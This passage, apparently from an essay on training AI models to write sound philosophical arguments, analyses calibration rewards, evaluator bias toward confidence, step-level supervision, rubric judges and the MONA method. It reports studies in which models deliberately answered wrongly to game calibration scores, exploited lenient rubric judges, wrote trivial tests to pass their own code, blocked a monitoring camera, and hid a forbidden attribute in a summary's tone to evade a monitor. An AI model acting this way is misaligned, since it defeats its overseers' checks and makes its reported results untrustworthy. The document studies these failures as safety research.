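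A single draft works best when ordinary work is useful and flawed work is very harmful. If an ordinary argument is worth 0.2 units and a flawed one does 10 units of harm, the average result is a gain of 0.14 units for a single draft and a loss of 0.42 units for a draft from the top 10%.

The harm a flawed argument does depends mostly on how it is used. A philosopher who asks a model for possible counterexamples to her own view can select among them as hard as she likes, because she loses only a few minutes on a bad one. A company that trains its next model on the selected arguments should be much more careful, since an error can affect everything that model writes. Moral advice calls for the same care when it will reach many people, most of whom won't check it.

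The price of selecting less also falls as models improve, since evaluators who reject drafts gain most when many of the drafts are poor.

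## Rewarding calibrated uncertainty

In the plain draft about happy people, the model admits that "better for" may have two meanings, and evaluators score that draft lower than the smooth one. Selecting less makes this penalty matter less often but doesn't remove it. Another remedy is to reward the model for being honest about its doubts. The model gives a probability that each draft's argument is sound, and it gets more reward when its probabilities are accurate. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims to which it gives a 70% probability turn out true. To reward calibration, developers need a rule for scoring probabilities. They also need an event that counts as the claim turning out true, which is much harder to find than a scoring rule.

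### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule takes a stated probability q and an outcome a, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and returns a loss. The rule is *proper* if the expected loss is lowest when q equals the event's true probability p. The best-known example is the Brier score, (a − q)², which comes from weather forecasting. The event happens with probability p, so the expected loss is

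p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when q = p. Therefore, only reporting the true probability minimises the expected loss.

Some plausible rules are not proper. If the loss were the absolute difference between a and q, someone who believed an event was 70% likely would minimize their expected loss by reporting 100%. Their expected loss would be 0.30, compared with 0.42 if they honestly reported 70%.

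Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a predictor with limited information or computing power can be uncertain about something already settled. An argument's soundness is settled once a model has written it, so the "true probability" that it is sound means the probability that the predictor's information supports.

### When approval settles the score

Suppose the smooth draft has a 0.8 probability of winning approval and a 0.3 probability of being sound. The model's average Brier loss depends on whether its forecast is scored against approval or soundness.

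| Model reports | Loss if approval settles it | Loss if soundness settles it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

Only approval can be observed, so the model learns to report 0.8, which is a perfectly calibrated forecast of whether the evaluator will approve. A reader who mistakes it for the probability that the argument is sound is worse off than with no number at all.

The Brier term also does nothing to make the model write sounder drafts. The reward that Damani and colleagues use is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss. If approval takes the place of correctness, a draft with probability p of approval, honestly reported, earns on average

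p − p(1 − p) = p².

The smooth draft receives a reward of 0.64, and a sounder draft with a 0.6 chance of approval receives 0.36. The gap is 0.28, compared with 0.20 under a plain approval reward. Adding the calibration term strengthens the incentive to write the more persuasive of two drafts whenever their chances of approval add up to more than 1.

### Training on questions with known answers

Where an answer key exists, rewarding calibration fixes a fault in ordinary training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a correct answer earns 1 point and both wrong answers and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper score answers this way. *Nature* published a later version in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

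Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A model with probability p of being right then expects p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is above zero only if p exceeds t. With a target of 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. (For 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with random targets in the prompt, but it largely ignored them and refused to answer too often, even when a wrong guess carried no penalty. They had more success training the model to state a probability, which a user could then compare with any target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a later method that returns to targets in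 the prompt and is meant to make the model adjust to them directly.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be uncertain. They also did a separate training run on mathematics. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.

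| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error, same subject | Calibration error, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, correctness reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, with Brier term | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

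Adding the Brier term barely reduced accuracy. On subjects outside the training data, the ordinary reward made calibration worse than before training, while the Brier term roughly halved calibration error. Most of the benefit came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the HotpotQA model trained with the ordinary reward to reason about its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

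If the Brier loss has too much weight in the reward, a model can gain by answering wrongly on purpose, because a certain failure is easy to forecast. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking. If k is the weight on the Brier loss and p is the probability that the model's answer is correct, an honest report earns p − kp(1 − p) on average. For k = 2 and p = 0.3 this is −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Honest reports earn at least 0 for every p only if k is at most 1. With k = 2, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the hardest questions in a modified HotpotQA fell from 21.0% to 9.6%. With the Brier score as the only reward, accuracy was close to zero on all the datasets, and the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence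 0. A philosophy model trained with the same reward could write arguments that nobody would approve and correctly forecast that they would be rejected.

### How far calibration carries over

The "other subjects" in the table, such as trivia, science and common sense, were new to the training but still had answer keys. Even on these subjects, confidence was off by 21 to 25 points on average.

In a harder test of transfer, Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model only on mathematics, then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions of which it could answer only about 6%. The chance that a correct answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 56% to 70%, and the Brier loss fell from 0.76 to 0.34. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill a model can transfer to subjects it knows little about. But the loss was still far above the roughly 0.05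 the model would have had by assigning 6% confidence to every answer. The model had learned something about which answers to doubt, but it was still much too confident overall.

Someone choosing between drafts needs a model to be more confident in the better one, and a model can get worse at this even as its calibration improves. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), training on examples of well-judged confidence cut calibration error on unfamiliar subjects from 46.9 to 25.5 points, but the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one fell from 65.7% to 61.2%. Reinforcement learning after this training gave better results on both measures than reinforcement learning alone. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) finds that stated confidence clusters at a few values that right and wrong answers share, even in models trained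 for calibration.

The strongest models still have this problem. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the Brier scores of 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of a guesser who is right a quarter of the time and reports 25% confidence.

Some researchers want to calibrate the judge instead of the writer. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that where no answer checker exists, about 80% of responses given a reward of 0.8 should be correct, and that this should remain true as training changes the model. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes a small classifier, trained with the Brier score, that estimates a model judge's uncertainty from its internal activity. Such estimates would help a philosophy project decide which drafts need a human reader.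 But calibrating a judge to correctness requires someone to label which judgements are correct, and if those labels are approvals, the judge will be calibrated to predict approval instead.

### Evaluators who prefer confidence

Evaluators also tend to mark down doubt, which works against the calibration reward. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed models to write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in either an authoritative or a cautious tone. The researchers checked a sample carefully and found more factual errors than crowdworkers had reported, and the gap was larger for the authoritative texts. The cautious texts had fewer factual errors than normal ones, partly because they were shorter, but crowdworkers thought they had more. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, though Hosking and colleagues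 note that good answers may simply sound more assertive.

Reward models showed the same preference for confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached high or low confidence scores to the same responses, and every reward model tested tended to prefer the high-confidence versions. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), every model judge, including GPT-4o, penalised phrases about how certain the writer was, especially phrases of doubt. These results concern older models, but the pattern has not obviously gone away. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the finding about human readers beyond English.

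A calibration reward and an approval reward can cancel out. Suppose a draft's approval score drops 15 points when the model honestly reports low confidence. If users then keep the best of ten drafts, they will mostly keep those that understate the model's doubts, however well it was trained to report them.

A project can hide the stated probability from evaluators until they have scored the draft, then restore it for later readers. This works for numbers and for stock phrases such as "I may be wrong". It works less well for the plain draft's remark that "better for" may have two senses, because that remark is part of the argument, and evaluators who don't see it are judging a different and weaker draft.

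### Hedging that wins trust

Evaluators who know about this bias may start rewarding doubt, which can teach the model to sound doubtful. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) includes a scoring guide for conversation that awards up to 4 points for hedging claims. According to the guide, hedging reduces the other person's urge to argue by showing that the speaker doesn't treat the claim as absolute. That helps in a conversation between people who disagree, but an evaluator who feels less urge to argue with a philosophical draft may also check it less.

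A hedge helps the reader identify weak steps only if it appears more often on weak steps than on strong ones. Suppose one step in ten is weak. If the model hedges 90% of its weak steps and 10% of its strong ones, a hedged step has a 50% chance of being weak. If it hedges 60% of both, a hedged step has a 10% chance of being weak, the same as any other step.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a user study in which the placement of hedges made a large difference. When the researchers put hedges on exactly the turns where the system was wrong, people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. When the system placed hedges using its own measure of uncertainty, no difference was statistically significant. Acceptance of the errors it failed to hedge rose from 56% to 62%, which could be chance but would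 be expected if readers take the absence of a hedge as reassurance.

Models don't hedge well without help. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) concludes that the words models use to express confidence are unreliable signs of it. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains a model to match its hedges to how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. The hedges then reflect how consistent the model's answers are, which may have little to do with whether they are true. If training on approval led a model to defend the same view of happy people every time, this method would remove its hedges.

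Calibration is harder to fake with stated probabilities than with tone, provided that the claims are eventually settled. On claims that are really 80% likely, a model that says 50% about everything has a Brier loss 0.09 higher, on average, than one that says 80%. A hedge like "Some philosophers would resist this step" carries no such penalty, because no event could show it to be miscalibrated.

### What the probability is about

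A philosophical draft can be uncertain in at least three ways, and a single number hides which one is meant. A model that accepts the total view might give these reports on the happy-people argument:

- Conclusion: a 75% chance that we have a reason to create happy people.
- Step: a 30% chance that "better for" keeps one meaning throughout the argument.
- Answerability: an 80% chance that the question has a correct answer at all.

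These reports are consistent because the conclusion can be probably true even if this argument for it is probably bad. But a reader who saw only "75% confident" would naturally take it as a favorable judgment of the argument.

Training a model's confidence in individual steps is hard, even in mathematics, because the answer key covers only the final answer. Wu and colleagues had a model rate every step of a solution, then combined the ratings and scored the result against whether the final answer was correct. If the ratings are multiplied, ten steps rated 80% each give about 11% for the whole solution. That 11% can be a good forecast for a wrong solution, even though 80% is far too high for the step containing the error. Using the lowest rating instead forces the model to rate a particular step low when it doubts the solution. On hard mathematics problems, with GPT-5 judging the individual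 steps, this raised the chance that a correct step got a higher rating than an incorrect one from 74% to 79%. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the model's confidence in its reasoning, along with its confidence in the answer.

The lowest rating given to any step is a sensible summary of a philosophical argument only if the conclusion depends on every step. Many drafts offer several independent reasons, and one bad reason need not weaken the others.

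Calibration is even harder to reward on questions that may have no answer. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model without enough information should say so with full confidence or offer a guess with confidence near zero. They also assume that every question has a definite set of correct answers. The framework of Kalai and colleagues allows "I don't know", but that response doesn't distinguish ignorance from the belief that there is nothing to know. A project could ask for separate probabilities that we have reason to create happy people, that we don't, and that there is no fact of the matter. But no event settles whether there is a fact of the matter either, so training can't reward a carefully considered 20% over one given for show.

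Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that every field using language models should report calibration alongside its main measure. They accept that defining both confidence and correctness for open-ended writing remains an open problem. Three substitutes for correctness look usable in philosophy.

### Forecasting a longer review

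A project can score the model's forecasts against the judgment of a better evaluator. The model forecasts whether a panel of specialists, given a week and each other's objections, would still judge the argument sound. The panel needn't read every draft. If it reviews one in twenty, chosen at random after the model has committed to its forecasts, the expected loss is a twentieth of what it would be with full review, and the same forecast still minimizes it. The choice must not depend on which drafts won quick approval, or the forecasts will be accurate only for drafts of that kind.

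Suppose the panel passes 90% of sound arguments and 20% of unsound ones. For a draft with a 0.3 chance of being sound, the honest forecast is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41.

This is much closer to 0.3 than to the 0.8 the model would have learned from quick approval. Such forecasts can expose misread premises, first impressions of brilliance, and anything else that fades with time and discussion.

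Forecasts of the panel's verdict after a week can't expose an error that the panel still misses then. When Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers time to reflect, the effect of the order of cases did not shrink, and a panel that read the nurse case first may be just as susceptible. The forecast also becomes less useful if developers train the writer to raise it. If the writer learns to get half of its unsound arguments past the panel, the honest forecast for the same draft, which has a 0.3 chance of being sound, rises to 0.62. It is safer to have a separate model make the forecasts, reward it only for accuracy, and keep its forecasts out of the writer's reward, so that they can warn readers without giving the writer a new target to optimize.

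### Consistency checks

Some errors can be detected without outside verification because a model's own outputs contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) presents a framework for finding such errors where nobody can yet verify individual answers, as with chess positions and forecasts. The framework compares a model's outputs on inputs whose correct answers must be related in a known way. In the simplest case, the inputs differ in a way that shouldn't matter, so the outputs should agree.

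Valid arguments supply further relations. If two premises entail a conclusion, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, so

P(conclusion) ≥ P(premise 1) + P(premise 2) − 1.

Suppose a model gives 0.9 to the existence premise, 0.9 to the reason premise and 0.5 to the conclusion. Given those premises, the conclusion should get at least 0.8, so at least one report is wrong. The model is then asked again about each sense of "better for" separately. In the loss sense, it gives the existence premise 0.05 and the reason premise 0.95, which lowers the bound to zero. In the preference sense, it gives them 0.85 and 0.5, which makes the bound 0.35. A conclusion at 0.5 is consistent with both sets of reports. The contradiction came from reading each premise in the sense that made it plausible, and this check can detect it without anyone deciding who is right about happy people.

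Damani and colleagues also checked whether their models' confidence in mutually exclusive answers added up to at most 1, as it should. For the model trained with the Brier term, the sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar subjects they exceeded 1, though by less than for the model trained on correctness alone.

The same method works on evaluators. If a philosopher's verdict on the newborn depends on whether she considered the nurse or the agonised child first, one of her two verdicts is mistaken, whatever the correct answer is.

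But a model that makes the same mistake everywhere can still pass the check. The model above could remove its contradiction by raising its probability for the conclusion to 0.8 while continuing to equivocate, and training it to pass the check would reward that repair as much as the right one. A dogmatic total utilitarian and a dogmatic defender of person-affecting views could both pass every check while disagreeing about nearly everything. Someone also has to decide which claims are logically related. The two premises entail the conclusion only if "better for" is one relation rather than two, and philosophers dispute whether it is.

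### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, designed a way to reward honest opinions when nobody can ever observe the truth. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how common every answer will be. An answer earns a high score if it turns out more common than the respondents collectively predicted. In logarithmic form, the score for an answer is

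ln(actual share ÷ predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Respondents earn a separate score for accurate predictions.

Suppose 100 philosophers say whether the smooth draft equivocates. Everyone predicts that 15% will say yes, but 30% do. "Yes" then scores ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69, and "no" scores ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19. Because the minority answer scores higher, an evaluator who suspects an equivocation has less reason to give the majority answer. Prelec proves that, under his assumptions, truthful answers maximise expected score even for people who believe they hold a minority view.

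The method has had some success with people. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested it by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, when a third of the items did not exist. The scoring heavily penalised claims to recognise the invented items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful.

Another idea is to treat an answer as more likely to be true if it is more common than people predicted. *Surprising Popularity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, observes that this method doesn't require anyone to discover the truth later, so it could apply to moral questions. It makes sense when a well-informed minority knows both the right answer and the popular mistake. For example, specialists who have studied "better for" might expect most readers to miss the equivocation, while those readers would not expect anyone to notice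 it.

The Bayesian truth serum rewards sincere answers, but people can be sincerely wrong. If 80% of evaluators sincerely judge a smooth but flawed draft to be sound, and the group predicted that 70% would, then "sound" is more common than predicted and earns the higher score. The method can reveal that evaluators are hiding doubts, but it doesn't help when they have none.

It also depends on how the respondents formed their opinions. *Collective Revelation* explains that results of this type assume beliefs based on independent random events whose distribution everyone knows. Philosophers who trained in the same departments and read the same papers fit that assumption poorly. Model evaluators built on one reward model fit it worse, and a thousand copies of one evaluator would mostly report the same opinion.

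## Training on the steps of reasoning instead of the verdict

A probability that a finished argument is sound doesn't tell a reader which part of it is weak, and it gives the model little guidance about what to change. Developers can instead try to reward good reasoning directly. "Process training" can mean at least four different things:

- Step scoring: an evaluator marks each step of the written reasoning, and the marks become the reward.
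- Approval in advance: an evaluator rewards each action for how useful it looks at the time, and nothing that happens later adds to the reward.
- Imitation: the model learns to reproduce good human reasoning, and nobody scores its own attempts.
- Process-focused evaluation: people decide how far to trust a model by studying how it behaves and what happens inside it.

Researchers usually use the term *process supervision* for scoring each step of reasoning. The alternative, *outcome supervision*, gives feedback only on the final result, such as a single score for a whole draft.

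### The case for supervising the process

In their 2022 post *Supervise process, not outcomes*, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought advise developers to reward reasoning that people can follow, instead of using results as a stand-in for good reasoning. A model rewarded for results can learn to get them by strategies that nobody understands.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, also argue that rewarding each action separately gives a model less reason to influence its evaluator. An assistant rewarded for a user's total satisfaction over many interactions gains by steering her towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If the reward for each action is only her rating of that action, a later change in her preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it. A model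 that discusses ethics with one reader for months could likewise gain by making her easier to convince, unless developers reward each reply separately.

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. Philosophy has no such measure, but that doesn't show that process feedback works there. Evaluators can judge steps only if they understand the task. For example, a developer can train a model to lay out computer chips by measuring power consumption, but only an expert in chip design could judge the individual decisions.

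### Step scoring in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K's school math problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. To train a reward model that scores steps, they had people read the model's solutions and mark the first serious mistake in each. They also measured how often a solution with the right answer contained a faulty step.

| Training and selection | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
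|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers, most common answer chosen | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions, most common answer chosen | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

A model rewarded for right answers was about as accurate as one trained to imitate human solutions, but it reached more of its right answers by bad reasoning. In one problem, it found the right number of face masks with a step claiming that "there are 2 days in a day". The figures for faulty steps are rough. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if two raters must agree that a step is wrong, and rises to 31.7% if one is enough.

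The reward model trained only on final answers did almost as well as the one trained on steps. Its scores even agreed with the human step labels more often (85% of the time) than with the labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer, and they warn that this may not hold in other subjects. A wrong step rarely leads to the right answer in school mathematics, but it often can in philosophy. For example, a bad argument for creating happy people still reaches a conclusion that a defender of the total view accepts. Labels that recorded only whether the conclusion was right would therefore reveal little about the steps.

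*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used harder problems and far more labels. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. A reward model trained on these labels then chose among many solutions from a separate model, which was not trained on the scores. Its choices were correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent exam questions, with 100 solutions to choose from, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

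These two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which both models learned from the same set. Training on step labels again gave better results. In the larger experiment, step scoring's advantage grew as the number of solutions to choose from rose into the hundreds and beyond, so step scores held up better than outcome scores under heavy selection.

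Known answers helped at nearly every stage of this work. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators a correct solution to compare with the one they were marking, and Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the correct final answer. Lightman and colleagues also chose mostly solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the model must have been wrong about at least one step in each. They estimate that this kind of selection made labels about 2.6 times as useful. Picking out those solutions required an answer key. The researchers say that nobody knows how far their results extend beyond mathematics.

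The neutral label raises a further doubt about using this method for philosophy. Labellers could use it for a step that was technically valid but subtly misleading, and the best results came from counting neutral steps as good. A misleading remark does little harm in mathematics if the calculation is right, but it is the main problem in the smooth draft about happy people.

### A term that changes meaning between steps

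The smooth draft can be written as four steps:

1. A painkiller is better for the patient than no painkiller, so the nurse has a reason to fetch it.
2. In general, if something is better for someone, we have a reason to bring it about.
3. A happy existence is better for a person than never existing.
4. So we have a reason to create happy people.

An evaluator who sees one step at a time will read each in whichever sense makes it plausible. She reads step 2 in the loss sense and step 3 in the preference sense, and passes both. She also passes step 4 because it has the form of a valid inference.

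In the consistency check's invented example, step 2 has a probability of 95% in the loss sense and 50% in the preference sense, and step 3 has 5% and 85%. Lightman and colleagues scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. If the evaluator takes the more plausible reading of each premise, the product is 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81. If she keeps to one sense throughout, it is about 0.05 in the loss sense and 0.43 in the preference sense. Step scoring has therefore given the argument a high score that neither consistent reading supports.

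The step scorers in the mathematics experiments had access to the earlier steps, so a scorer could catch the shift if it compared the meanings as well as the words. A project can make this comparison explicit by having the writer define "better for" at the start and having evaluators check every later use against the definition. For a term that appears in six steps, this takes six checks, while comparing every pair of steps would take 15. The checks can't settle whether step 2 is true in the preference sense, but with them in place the writer has to defend it in that sense.

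### Twenty steps at 95%

Even if evaluators judge every step accurately, a long argument can be much weaker than its steps. Take an argument with twenty steps, all of which have to hold. If each is sound with probability 95%, independently of the others, the whole argument is sound with probability

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

For a 20-step argument to be 90% reliable, each step would have to be about 99.5% reliable. Small errors by the evaluators also compound. If they rate every step at 98% when 95% is correct, the product is 67% instead of 36%.

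The argument's reliability depends heavily on whether its steps fail independently. If the same misreading would ruin every step, the steps fail together and the argument could be up to 95% reliable. If no two steps ever fail together, the twenty 5% chances of failure add up to 100%, and the argument never holds.

Multiplying the marks also rewards a writer for using fewer steps. If evaluators give a combined step the same 95% they give a single one, merging twenty steps into ten raises the score from 36% to 60% without improving the argument. Using the lowest mark as the score removes this incentive, but then a chain of twenty doubtful steps scores as well as a single doubtful step. It is safer to have a separate model divide the draft into steps, so that the writer can't choose the divisions that score best.

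### Approval of steps is still approval

The same people or models that used to judge whole drafts now score the steps, so training on those scores is still training on approval. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model that scores steps is a learned judge and can be gamed like one that scores answers. The paper proposes replacing some of the learned judgements with checks that a program can run, such as whether a step's result has the declared type.

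Defenders of step scoring can reply that steps are easier to judge and leave less room for rhetoric. A writer would find it hard to move a reader from a patient in pain to a delighted newborn in one sentence. Evaluators can also read the steps in random order, or as plainly restated by another model, which weakens the effects of order and style. They judge whether one line follows from two others instead of whether an essay is convincing, and this narrower task is much closer to spotting the plain logical errors that readers can easily confirm.

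This reply works for flaws inside a step, but reading steps separately makes flaws between steps harder to see. For example, readers of whole drafts might miss 65% of both kinds of flaw, while readers of separate steps might miss 30% of flaws inside a step and every flaw between steps. If 20 of 100 flaws lie between steps, readers of separate steps miss 44 flaws instead of 65, but 20 of those 44, or 45%, lie between steps. If training pushes the model towards flaws that readers miss, the share of all its flaws that lie between steps will grow, and once that share passes half, reading whole drafts will catch more flaws.

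Showing evaluators the whole draft while they mark its steps helps them see how the steps connect, but it also exposes them to the rhetoric again. Two separate readings seem more promising, one to judge individual claims put in plain language and one only to check whether terms and assumptions stay the same. Step scoring can then narrow the gap between what evaluators approve and what is sound, though it doesn't reduce how strongly training selects for approval.

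Some methods of scoring steps still depend on the final verdict. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) notes that training a reward model to score steps doesn't necessarily require labels on the steps. Developers can estimate a step's value from how often attempts that include it succeed. In mathematics, success means reaching the right answer, but in philosophy it would mean winning approval for the whole draft. Written reasoning may not show how a model actually reached its answer, and rewarding the reasoning for looking good can make it a less accurate record.

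### Rubrics

Many philosophical drafts don't divide neatly into steps. For open-ended answers, developers often split the verdict with a rubric, a list of criteria such as "defines the key term" or "answers the strongest objection". A model judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is usually

Σ w·s / Σ w,

where w is a criterion's weight and s is 1 if the judge thinks the answer meets it and 0 otherwise.

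Recent experiments show that models learn to exploit these rewards too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong model as judge. A panel of three stronger models graded the same answers against the same rubrics but was not used in training. Among the criteria that the weak judge newly credited, the share that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, this share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise over time.

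Mahmoud and colleagues classified more than 53,000 of these mistaken credits. Judges gave credit when only part of a compound requirement was met, treated unstated claims as stated, or checked a claim too loosely. One kind of loose checking, which the researchers call concept substitution, is accepting a related but distinct concept in place of the one in the rubric. A judge that does this could well accept one sense of "better for" when the argument requires the other. The strong judge made far fewer mistakes than the weak one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same.

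A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. When the panel followed the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the strong medical judge over the original model on 85.8% of prompts. When the panel judged without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

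Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a reason but haven't shown that it is the cause. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% was for accuracy or things to avoid. A philosophy rubric would probably have the same imbalance, since its author can list the distinctions a good answer should draw but not every way an answer could go wrong. An easy test is to delete the passage that should have earned a credit and score the draft again. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that the draft can still receive the credit.

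Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked the same problem over a training run. The training judge's score for a medical model climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell. To counter this, they ignored a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick would work every time. With about half the criteria dropped, the stronger judge's average score late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The science model still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when all the criteria were used.

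Repeated criteria weaken this protection. If three criteria all reward the same careful tone and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also try dropping similar criteria as a group. Neither version helps if the judge's taste biases every criterion, because that bias remains whichever criteria are left out. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true quality plus a bias plus noise, which closely resembles the earlier model of approval as soundness plus persuasiveness. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training begins.

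Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric provided, then compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns what the rubric rewards. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training, around when the panel's scores peaked, although the training judge's scores kept rising. A philosophy project could use this sign without gold labels, but it can't show whether the rubric rewards sound arguments. The panels in these studies are also models, so much of the evidence compares one evaluator's approval with that of better evaluators.

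### Approval in advance

Even accurate marks for steps don't stop a model from using one step to prepare for a later one. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for the rewards that follow it, so an early step gets more credit if it makes a later step easier to pass. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this *multi-step reward hacking* when the model needs at least two steps to get the undeserved reward. The shift in "better for" fits this description if evaluators mark each premise as the model writes it.

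MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The model takes one action, and an evaluator rates it before seeing any results. The rating can include how useful she expects the action to be for the rest of the task. Training then makes the action more or less likely on the basis of that rating and any immediate reward. When the model takes its next action, the reward for it never flows back to the earlier one. In symbols, the two methods choose action i to maximise

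- ordinary reinforcement learning: rᵢ + expected later rewards
- MONA: rᵢ + approvalᵢ

where rᵢ is the immediate reward.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. A judge marked the tests for correctness but not for how much of the task they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which bad programs could pass. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on independent tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had prompted the model to be a bad programmer, so the size of the gain may not carry over to normal use.

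In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the application using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but in the invented data nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. The model trained in the ordinary way hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. It praised a Welsh applicant's very low ratio of debt to income, but stressed how little money an otherwise identical English applicant had left over. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

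The third setting was a simple game in which an agent had to push one block into a hole in view of a camera. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera's view and pushed in two blocks. An agent trained with MONA pushed in only one, as intended.

In the programming and loan settings, both methods received the same rewards for each step, so the experiments also show that step scores alone don't prevent multi-step hacking. Farquhar and colleagues warn that step scores can make a bad process harder to detect, because the model learns to make each step look good while still pursuing the final reward.

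Approval has to come from the evaluator's judgement, without help from actual results. When Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of a model finish the loan task and used its success as the approval, the hidden nationality returned. Forecasts by powerful predictors carry a similar risk. Traders in a prediction market, for example, might notice the hidden nationality and forecast a high reward without telling anyone why. In philosophy, an evaluator should therefore ask whether a step helps show whether the conclusion is true, not whether it will help the finished argument win approval.

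MONA does not prevent faults that need only one step. Farquhar and colleagues' examples are an agent that flatters a user in a single reply and a program that stores the expected test answers. A philosophical draft that the model writes in one go and an evaluator marks once is also a single step, so the smooth draft would earn the same 80 points under MONA as under ordinary training.

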